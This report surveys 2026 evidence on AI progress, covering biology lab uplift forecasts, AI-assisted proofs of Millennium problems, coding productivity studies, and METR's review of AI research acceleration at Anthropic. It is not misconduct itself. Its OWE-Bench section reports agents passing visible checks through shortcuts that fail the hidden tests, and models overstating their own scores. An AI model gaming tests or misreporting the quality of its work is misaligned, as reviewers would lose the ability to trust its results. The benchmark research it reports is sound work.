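Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compared the median forecasts with the outcome:

| Group | Completion with AI | Completion with internet only | Ratio of the two |
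|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 16% | 8% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 27% | 12% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.8 |

The forecasters clearly overestimated how many novices would finish with AI. Four successes out of 77 are consistent with a true rate of up to about 13%, well below the median forecast of 27%. The trial is much weaker evidence that they overestimated AI's relative benefit, because the 95% interval for the ratio on the main measure runs from 0.24 to 2.62 and includes every ratio in the table. Virologists were the furthest off on how many people would finish, but their ratio of 1.3 is the closest to the pooled estimate of 1.42.

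Superforecasters did best overall. They tend to expect less from AI, which helped them here but made them the worst of the specialist panels on benchmarks. Two of their rivals' errors came from misjudging the laboratory work itself, since the virologists also expected 30% of the internet group to finish.

After learning the result, forecasters lowered their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their median estimate was 0.7% if a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it.

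The two risk surveys are hard to reconcile. In the earlier one, the median expert thought the risk would rise fivefold if AI reached a set of capabilities, including a test score. Forecasters in the later one thought a fivefold improvement in laboratory success would slightly more than double it. The respondents and scenarios differed, but laboratory success is more direct evidence of danger, so one would expect it to have the larger effect. Probably either the experts gave test scores too much weight or the forecasters gave laboratory skill too little.

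The trial does not set an upper limit on how much AI can help. Its participants were novices with four hours of training in using AI, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. The trial also supplied the materials and simplified some tasks, so it cannot show whether anyone could complete a whole project alone. Forecasters expected a completion rate with AI of only 7% if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% with 2030 models. Actual rates could easily exceed these forecasts if AI's help with laboratory work improved as quickly as its benchmark scores have.

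### A mathematical result expected in 2054

The largest errors in the other direction were in mathematics. According to Todd, the median researcher in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. The exact year deserves little weight, because the same survey's date for machines outperforming people at every task, presumably including mathematics, is about 12 years earlier.

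Optimists were also too cautious. Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known solutions and having new ideas. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the result. Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

AI systems solved the questions with known solutions first. When Epoch AI released Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest level, in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Between the two results, Epoch AI corrected the set and cut it from 50 problems to 43, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but no plausible correction could explain a rise that large.

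In 2026, AI also began to solve some open problems, which, unlike benchmark problems, have no known answers. Smithsonian Magazine reports that an internal OpenAI model solved a problem that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. By October, Todd counted hundreds more open problems as solved. That count relies on OpenAI's own claims, and the company warned that results without a computer-checked proof could contain errors.

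#### Navier–Stokes

OpenAI's most prominent claim concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether a smooth flow can break down, with some quantity becoming infinite in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can.

OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents on the problem, and they reached a solution after 88 hours. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates that the computing would have cost $6 million to $10 million at OpenAI's public prices. Turning the proof into code that a computer could check took another 17 hours, according to OpenAI figures quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

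Specialists were less surprised than the 2054 forecast suggests. The mathematician Martin Hairer told NPR that everyone agreed this would be the next Millennium problem to be solved. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic were already close to a solution, with help from AI. OpenAI started its effort after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the Millennium problems, though it denies using Buckmaster and Alpöge's prompts or proofs.

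OpenAI's proof also adds an external force, chosen to make the flow break down. Globes' *אחרי סערת OpenAI* reports that this drew criticism from mathematicians who wanted to know whether a flow could break down without one. On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster claimed to have proved the harder version, which has no external force.

### How far the proofs have been checked

Much of the confidence in these results comes from Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks that each step follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms or earlier results, so people can run the check without understanding the proof.

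Code can pass the check without proving the theorem people have in mind. A mistake in a definition could turn a famous problem into an easy one with the same name. Someone still has to compare the statement in the code, which is usually far shorter than the proof, with the original question.

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, which he had produced with Anthropic's Claude. Just a day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) announced that the proof was correct.

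The volunteers started with a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted for Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same output. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in the code matched the vetted statement. Several checkers written in different programming languages then accepted the proof, so a bug in one of them is unlikely to have let an error through.

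The other claims have reached different stages:

| Claim | Announced in 2026 | Status by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes, with an external force (OpenAI) | 8 September | The Lean code compiles, but differs from the written proof |
| Kakeya conjecture in every dimension (OpenAI) | 26 October | OpenAI has released the AI's output for experts to study |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis is false (OpenAI) | 26 October | OpenAI has released the AI's output for experts to study |
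| Yang–Mills theory exists (OpenAI) | 26 October | Five physicists have accepted the Lean proof, but the written proof is unpublished |
| Riemann Hypothesis (Alpöge, with Claude) | 20 November | The Lean community has certified the proof |
| Navier–Stokes, without an external force (Alpöge and Buckmaster) | 20 November | No official recognition |

The Kakeya conjecture is about how small a region can be if a needle can point in every direction inside it. The Exponential Time Hypothesis sets a limit on how fast a computer can solve certain problems. Yang–Mills theory describes three of the four fundamental forces. Its prize problem has two parts, and OpenAI claims only the first, that the theory is mathematically sound.

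A study led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge revealed the mismatch in the Navier–Stokes work on 6 October. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a valid solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs. If so, the computer check supports the theorem but not the proof in the paper that people are trying to learn from.

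OpenAI chose the committee that checked the Yang–Mills claim. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the members confirmed that the code addressed the right problem but said they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. The committee has published about a million lines of Lean code, so outsiders can at least repeat the computer check.

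No one has received a prize for any of this. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which runs the Millennium prizes, requires publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. The institute said in September that the Navier–Stokes problem had "apparently been settled". The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that OpenAI will not claim the prize. The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), from 4 December, describes the Riemann proof as formally verified but says rigorous human understanding is still to come.

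These delays barely reduce the error in the 2054 forecast. AI beat the median by about 28 years if a correct proof is enough, and an official award in 2030 would still be 24 years early. Whether the forecast has been met depends more on how much of the work AI has to do. Alpöge steered the research on the Riemann Hypothesis, though he wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. OpenAI's agents seem to have worked more independently on Navier–Stokes, so Navier–Stokes is the better test of whether AI solved a problem.

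LEAP's experts did better, since a result in 2026 is early but hardly contradicts their 60% chance by 2040. They also had an easier goal to forecast, because their question required only substantial help from AI, and they answered after another year of rapid progress.

### Cheap and expensive checks

When work can be checked easily and reliably, as code can, developers can automate rewards in training. They can also have agents make a huge number of attempts and keep those that pass. If each attempt has a one-in-1,000 chance of success, 3,000 independent attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. A laboratory that could run only 20 attempts would have a 2% chance.

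The Navier–Stokes effort took about four and a half days from the start of the first agent to a checked proof. Novices in the biology trial needed eight weeks to make a few attempts at each task, partly because cells take time to grow and more computing power does not speed up their growth.

Biology provides some evidence for this explanation. AI has improved quickly on questions with an answer key or a scoring guide, but its effect on laboratory work has been modest or unclear. The comparison is imperfect because the trial measured people using AI, while the question sets measured AI alone. Beginners might have lacked the manual skill to carry out even perfect advice.

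Easy checking is clearly not sufficient for progress, either. A proof of the second part of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the masses of particles, would be just as easy to check in Lean as a proof of the first. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, guesses that it is "pretty far off". The proof of the first part built on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and Witten sees no comparable starting point for the second. People had also recently made a lot of progress on Navier–Stokes.

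Mathematicians also want a correct proof to help them understand the mathematics. James Maynard of the University of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Lean does not score clear explanations or useful new ideas, so training and repeated attempts cannot improve these in the same way as correctness.

Slow experiments delay evidence about AI as well as the science itself. The novice trial began in June 2025 and its results appeared in February 2026, nearly eight months later. At a four-month doubling time, the best models' time horizons would have grown about fourfold in that time. A new model's score on virology questions is available within days of its release, but by the time a trial shows what people can do with the model in a laboratory, developers have already replaced it.

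## Field experiments and workplace data

Software developers already record every change they make to a program, so AI's effects are much easier to track in their work than in a biology laboratory. Deciding what counts as useful is harder. A developer can write more code without finishing more software, and a company can release more software that nobody uses. Studies of coding at work measure different things, which explains much of their disagreement.

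### METR's trial in early 2025

The most careful experiment on AI and coding is now mainly of historical interest, because it tested tools from early 2025. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

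The developers expected AI to cut the time per task by 24%, and afterwards they believed the reduction had been 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). METR also asked outside experts to predict the result. Economists expected a 39% reduction and machine-learning experts 38%, so here, unlike on most benchmarks, the experts overestimated AI.

Assigning tasks at random is the best way to show cause and effect. The developers also defined each task before it was assigned, so they could not look more productive with AI by writing longer code or splitting the work into smaller pieces. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* (2025) examines other possible explanations. Developers left only 13 tasks unfinished, divided evenly between the two conditions. The slowdown did not fade over time, as it might have if developers had at first worked extra hard on tasks without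 AI to outperform it. Developers who reported using AI normally were slowed down less than those who were experimenting or using it as much as possible, but even they were no faster than without it.

The setting was unfavourable to AI. These developers knew their projects extremely well, the projects averaged over a million lines of code, and reviewers held changes to high standards. The trial does not show how much AI helps beginners or people starting new projects, or what it adds when it leads people to attempt work they would otherwise have skipped. It also gives reason to doubt self-reports more generally, because people who had just done the work were wrong even about whether AI had helped.

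*AI 2027* overestimated uplift in early 2025, partly because these results were not yet out. An author at the AI Futures Project wrote in a reply to readers that the team's uplift estimate for late 2025 was about what they had previously assumed for early 2025, so the scenario started more than half a year ahead on this measure.

### Why the follow-up was hard to interpret

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). The returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both results are consistent with no effect. The estimate for the original group went from 19% slower to 18% faster. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a survey of the literature, mistakenly describes it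 as essentially unchanged, possibly because METR reports the new result as "a speedup of -18%".

METR does not trust these numbers, because the people and tasks that AI helps most were often missing. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier.

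Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six. AI would cut the total from 100 hours to 80, a saving of 20%. If the developer keeps two of the four tasks that AI helps with out of the trial, the expected saving on the remaining eight is 12.5%, and if the developer keeps out all four, it is zero.

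Other problems made the data worse. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, so they could not say how long the task had taken. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

METR thinks that AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but that its data are only very weak evidence of how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis, adjusts for the missing tasks and developers using assumptions deliberately chosen to favour AI, and arrives at a speed-up of about 20%. The paper does not present this figure as a best guess, and the true speed-up could be higher, because there are no data on the developers who refused to join.

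This kind of trial will get harder to run as AI gets better, because fewer people will agree to work without it. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and tasks that developers cannot choose. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. That would give developers less reason to hold back particular tasks, but would probably drive away even more of those who rely on AI.

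### What maintainers would accept

In March 2026, METR reported another test of whether benchmark success is useful. It had asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, to review 296 AI-written solutions to problems from SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers covered three of the benchmark's 12 projects and did not know which solutions came from AI.

Maintainers do not always agree about what is good enough, so METR mixed in 47 human solutions that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model with 34% of its solutions accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed the automated tests. Some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, while others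 broke other code or did not fix the original problem.

METR fitted its usual curve to the SWE-bench results and found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes when graded by automated tests, but only about eight minutes when graded by maintainers. The difference is about 2.6 doublings, or 10 to 11 months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. The exact figures are unreliable because most SWE-bench problems are short and the benchmark gives only rough ranges for how long they take people.

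The review shows that passing tests is quite different from producing acceptable code. It does not show that the models could not produce it, because each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise the work after a reviewer objected. METR suspects that better instructions could fix many of the problems. The study also included no model newer than Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

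For forecasting, it matters more whether the gap is growing. The automated scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than the maintainers' scores, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR kept only the models that were the best available at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. These data cannot settle the dispute between Naam and Redwood Research over whether the gap is widening.

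### More code than finished software

Observational studies follow far more people than METR's trials and can cover newer tools, but they don't randomly assign who uses AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before merging.

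The company roughly reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. But that increase includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company over that period.

He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 after starting to use AI, while those colleagues go from 20 to 24. The developer's output has grown 1.5-fold and the colleagues' 1.2-fold, so the estimated effect of AI is 1.5/1.2, or 1.25. The size of the answer depends a great deal on the comparison:

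| Comparison | Pull requests per developer |
|---|---|
| Raw change from early 2025 to April 2026 | 2.09 times |
| Same developer before and after AI, allowing for one company-wide shift | 1.72 times |
| Same developer, compared with colleagues in the same month | 1.46 times |
| Compared only with colleagues who had not yet adopted AI | 1.14 to 1.18 times |

The third row is the estimate that He and colleagues prefer. The two estimates in the last row average over all the months after adoption, and neither is significant at the 5% level. They think these averages are too low because the benefits of AI grew as people used it more. The method works only if adopters would otherwise have followed the same trend as their colleagues, so a developer who started using AI and decided to work harder in the same month would bias the result.

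Engineers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Longer hours could explain at most a fifth of the gain. However, nobody measured how much the extra code accomplished. The company also did not limit spending on AI tools, which makes it an unusually favourable case.

The study helps explain why AI did so poorly in METR's first trial. Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain that was not statistically significant. METR's developers worked on large, mature projects. Many were also new to Cursor, while at the company in the study, the gains kept growing for at least nine months after a developer adopted AI.

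#### The cost of checking

Human review did not keep up with the extra code at the same company. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review filled much of the gap. The company did not have to undo a larger share of its changes, so quality did not suddenly collapse. But reversals are a crude measure that can miss defects, outages and code that becomes hard to maintain.

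The speed may be causing more problems at other companies. *Vibe Coding* cites data that the software-analytics company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. By May 2026, review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than individual output. Faros sells tools for monitoring developers, and its data show only that these measures rose together.

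The evidence from public AI projects is less alarming. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers repositories from 224 organisations and finds traces of AI in 17% of pull requests by the end of the period. This is a minimum, because many uses of AI leave no trace. Throughout the period, humans reviewed around 80% of pull requests without traces of AI, and the rate for those with traces was typically about eight percentage points lower. The difference disappears when the analysis weights the data by contributor, which suggests that a few very active contributors account for it.

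#### From commits to releases

The largest of these studies, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), tracks AI's effect through to finished software. It combines records of more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub with data on their AI use, then matches AI users with similar developers and compares what happened after adoption. Autocomplete tools raised the number of commits, or saved changes, by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the total increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%.

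Most of the gain did not reach users. According to MIT Sloan, where Demirer works, the 180% increase in coding activity led to only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. App stores received somewhat more new apps, but total downloads did not rise to match.

Demirer and colleagues attribute this to human bottlenecks. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25. This number measures how easily one input can replace the other, and anything well below 1 means that each is of limited use without more of the other. Economists often write this relationship as

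Y = (½A^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where Y is output, A is the contribution of AI-assisted coding, H is human effort and σ is the elasticity. The equal weights of one half are only for illustration. With σ = 0.25, ρ is −3. If A rises 2.8-fold, as commits did, and H stays the same, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited AI coding would raise it by no more than 26%, because people would still have to decide what to build, check it and release it.

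Matching makes the comparison fairer, but developers who adopt AI may still be more ambitious than those who do not, or may adopt it just as they begin a large project. Releases and downloads are also incomplete measures of value. A program that saves a company's accountants an hour a day might never appear in an app store, and people have limited time for new apps, even good ones. The study is good evidence that a large increase in coding activity does not produce an equal increase in released software, but weaker evidence about how much the additional software is worth.

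### Long engineering and research tasks

If humans are the bottleneck because they have to check AI's work, AI could remove that bottleneck by learning to judge its own results. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the company Mercor, tests this on 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database. Agents had between four and 18 hours per task. Those are hours of agent time, so they are not comparable with METR's time horizons.

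For each task, an agent can see some example cases but is scored on hidden ones. A score of 0% means no improvement on the starting solution, and 100% is an estimate of what current technology could achieve. In November 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 54.6%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 44.2%.

On the 21 tasks where the comparison was possible, solutions scored 18 percentage points higher on the visible cases than on the hidden ones. About one in seven software attempts passed every check available to the agent and then scored zero on the hidden tests. For example, when asked to speed up a version of the Python programming language, GPT-6.1 Sol found shortcuts for the practice programs instead of improving the core of the system.

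Cole and colleagues also had each model read the record of its own run and forecast its hidden score. All 14 models were too optimistic, by 13 to 40 points, with an average of 21. Their 80% intervals contained the true score only 55% of the time. In a follow-up test on two tasks, telling agents to validate their work more carefully did not improve their scores, because they mostly repeated checks on the cases they already had.

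The models were better at comparing their own attempts. Choosing the attempt with the highest forecast achieved about 40% of the gain from always choosing the best one. An agent can therefore often pick its best design without knowing whether that design is good enough to use. A company needs that second judgement before it can stop using a human reviewer.

The scores are low partly because of how Mercor built the benchmark. It rejected tasks on which a leading agent did well, and accepted only 26 of roughly 400 that had passed its automated checks, so the results cannot show how agents perform on typical engineering work. The overconfidence is more informative, although it may also be greater on tasks chosen for their difficulty. Some hidden cases also differed from the visible ones by design, and leaving out the two most extreme tasks reduces the gap from 18 points to 12.

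Research is harder to judge than engineering because a technically sound experiment may not answer the question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two machine-learning papers. The questions were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A check with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Two case studies can show how agents fail but not how often, and the authors might prefer their own approach.

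### Adoption and employment

AI has spread quickly among programmers and more slowly among businesses in general. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code*, trained a classifier to recognise AI-written code and estimated that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States. Using a Census Bureau survey, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of US firms using AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. Large companies are further along. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on their operating profit stayed at 37%, which suggests that adoption is a poor guide to how much firms gain from AI.

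The employment evidence is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% lower than among their peers, but they found no widespread displacement of workers. AI could have caused this gap by taking over routine work that companies used to give to beginners. So could a fall in technology hiring for other reasons, since exposed jobs are not a random sample of all jobs. Even if AI caused the whole gap, it would show that companies were replacing young workers or not hiring them, but not how much more those companies produced.

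### Impressive early, useful late

These findings may fit together if AI systems become impressive as early as the forecasters who expected fast progress predicted, but don't become useful until the later dates predicted by those who expected slow progress. The maintainers' rejections and the shortfall in releases support this explanation, as does the original METR trial, in which nearly everyone expected too much of the AI tools.

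Revenue is the most obvious counterexample, because it has grown faster than even bullish forecasters predicted. Companies do not usually spend tens of billions of dollars a year on something that is impressive but not useful, though some of that spending is on experiments that may not last.

However, revenue can grow much faster than useful output. At the company He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Anthropic's coding agent rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, about 20-fold, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. Some of this replaced spending on Cursor, which the figures leave out, but spending per pull request clearly rose a great deal. The tool may still have been a bargain, because if a developer costs the company $12,000 a month, a gain in useful output of about 7% would pay for it. So fast revenue growth shows that AI was already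 worth buying, but the gains per worker could still be fairly modest.

The claim also does not distinguish a delay from a slower rate of progress. A constant gap between passing tests and doing acceptable work would only delay usefulness, by about ten months on the maintainers' figures, whereas a widening gap would make usefulness grow more slowly. METR's maintainer data are too noisy to show whether the gap is constant or widening, and no other study here has tracked the same measure of finished work across enough generations of models.

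A slow conversion of code into finished software could also speed up abruptly. In the illustrative formula above, a 2.8-fold rise in AI coding lifts output by only 24% while human capacity stays fixed. If better tools then doubled how much people could check and release, output would jump to about 2.3 times its original level, even with no further improvement in coding. The overconfidence in *OWE-Bench* suggests that agents are not yet ready to do that checking alone, but a forecast that only extended recent growth in releases would miss such a jump.

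## Evidence from inside AI developers

AI research automation means using AI to do the research and engineering that produces better AI. If it speeds up progress, a forecast that extends past trends will be too low even if it fits them perfectly, because AI could do little of this work during most of the years those trends cover. The best evidence on whether this is happening comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which use their strongest models for research before releasing them. Both publish figures on it, and in 2026 Anthropic also let METR examine its internal data.

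### When better AI speeds up its own development

A developer can make models more capable by using more training compute or by improving the software, meaning the algorithms and training methods that determine how much ability a model gets from each unit of compute. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses a simple model in which researchers' labour (L) and compute for experiments (K) are equally important, so the pace of software progress is proportional to √(L × K). If labour quadruples and experiment compute stays the same, the pace only doubles, because researchers still need compute to test their ideas.

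Better AI adds to labour, but progress also gets harder, because researchers find the easiest improvements first. Suppose that each doubling of software efficiency multiplies labour by m and makes further progress d times as hard. With experiment compute fixed, each doubling then changes the pace by a factor of

√m / d

If this factor is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last and growth sustains itself. If it is below 1, each doubling takes longer. The table shows what happens if d is 2 and the first doubling takes six months:

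| Increase in labour per doubling (m) | Change in pace | First three doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.71 | 6, 8.5 and 12 months |
| 4 times | 1 | 6, 6 and 6 months |
| 8 times | 1.41 | 6, 4.2 and 3 months |

With an eightfold increase, the model produces an unlimited number of doublings within about 20 months. That is impossible, so something the model leaves out, such as a limit on software efficiency, would have to prevent it.

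AI also helps when m is only 2, but not enough to offset the growing difficulty, so the developer needs more staff or computing power to keep up the pace. AI could therefore double a company's pace of progress without setting off self-sustaining growth.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal surveys, and records of training compute, algorithmic efficiency and headcount. They also held about 15 interviews with key staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) calls this access unprecedented.

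METR took no payment for the work, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models. One team member had been discussing a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

The redactions were a bigger problem. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, while METR could disclose only that information had been removed and whether its conclusions depended on it. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal for such an important question.

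Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and might help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This is a good reason to withhold descriptions of new techniques, but a less convincing one for summary figures such as estimates of algorithmic progress, which Anthropic also withheld. Competitors could learn from those figures how fast Anthropic was moving, but not how to do the same.

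### A steeper line since October 2025

Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. Their conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a reliable way to score the result.

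The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR's estimate depends partly on models that the public cannot use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. They finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic's earlier estimate, in the system card (the technical report published with a model) for Claude Haiku 5.5, was a 1.7-fold acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

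METR also repeated the calculation with other statistical methods, benchmarks and sets of models. The results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, though most were near two. This range is wider than the 95% interval because the interval holds those choices fixed.

When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. METR gives two possible reasons for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, so comparing it with them would understate its progress.

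#### A larger model or a delayed technique

The philosopher Toby Ord also arrives at 1.4, but by a different method. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and larger runs tend to produce a one-off jump in ability. If the analysis allows for that jump, the slope changes less from before it to after it. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez calls this the strongest objection she has seen. She also reports the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris's reply that the benchmark scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic allowed it to publish. This is a fair defence of METR, but everyone else still has to rely on the evidence that Ord criticised.

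In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests a more troubling explanation, that Anthropic may have gotten the same benefit from reinforcement learning as OpenAI, but a year later. In this technique, a model makes many attempts and gets rewards for good ones. Developers use large amounts of it to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The ECI's growth rate nearly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models were introduced. That acceleration was mostly at OpenAI, and Anthropic's models did not start improving faster until late 2025, when their rate also roughly doubled.

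Epoch AI found some support for the first half of this account. It tested which curves best predicted data they had not been fitted to, and found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, apparently driven by reasoning models. Coding agents were not good enough in 2024 to have caused that year's acceleration, so the pace of a developer's progress can double without AI doing much of the research.

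Anthropic's progress has stayed fast for a year, but that is not much evidence that AI caused the acceleration. Rodriguez argues that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but could not explain why it has lasted. But according to nostalgebraist, OpenAI's faster rate of progress after 2024 stayed roughly constant, so a new technique can apparently raise the rate for a long time.

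#### Whether the index measures the right thing

AECI could exaggerate the acceleration because it covers tasks that are easy to check. METR also thinks Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison. The benchmarks in the index are increasingly saturated.

The index might also understate progress. Scores in mathematics have not accelerated much, even though AI has started to solve problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades. METR also saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months. The public evidence makes it likely that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks has sped up, but it fits a speed-up of 1.4 times almost as well as a doubling.

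### How much of the speed-up AI caused

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but says this figure is very uncertain. It thinks other causes contributed a lot in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since.

If AI caused 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration, AI alone would have made progress about 1.72 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), which is close to the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues used for their forecasts in November.

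METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. Anthropic was using more compute every year, but the rate of growth had not increased. Tadepalli's suggestion that extra computing power for experiments explains part of the change could still be right, because experiments are separate from the main training runs. METR's reasons for attributing most of the current speed-up to AI are mostly redacted.

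#### How much help researchers would need

Doubling the overall pace of progress would require AI to speed up researchers by much more than two times. If software again accounts for half of progress and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast. By Cotra's square-root rule, labour then has to rise ninefold. The same calculation gives these figures for other speed-ups:

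| Overall speed-up | Software speed-up needed | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1.9 times | 2.8 times | 7.8 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

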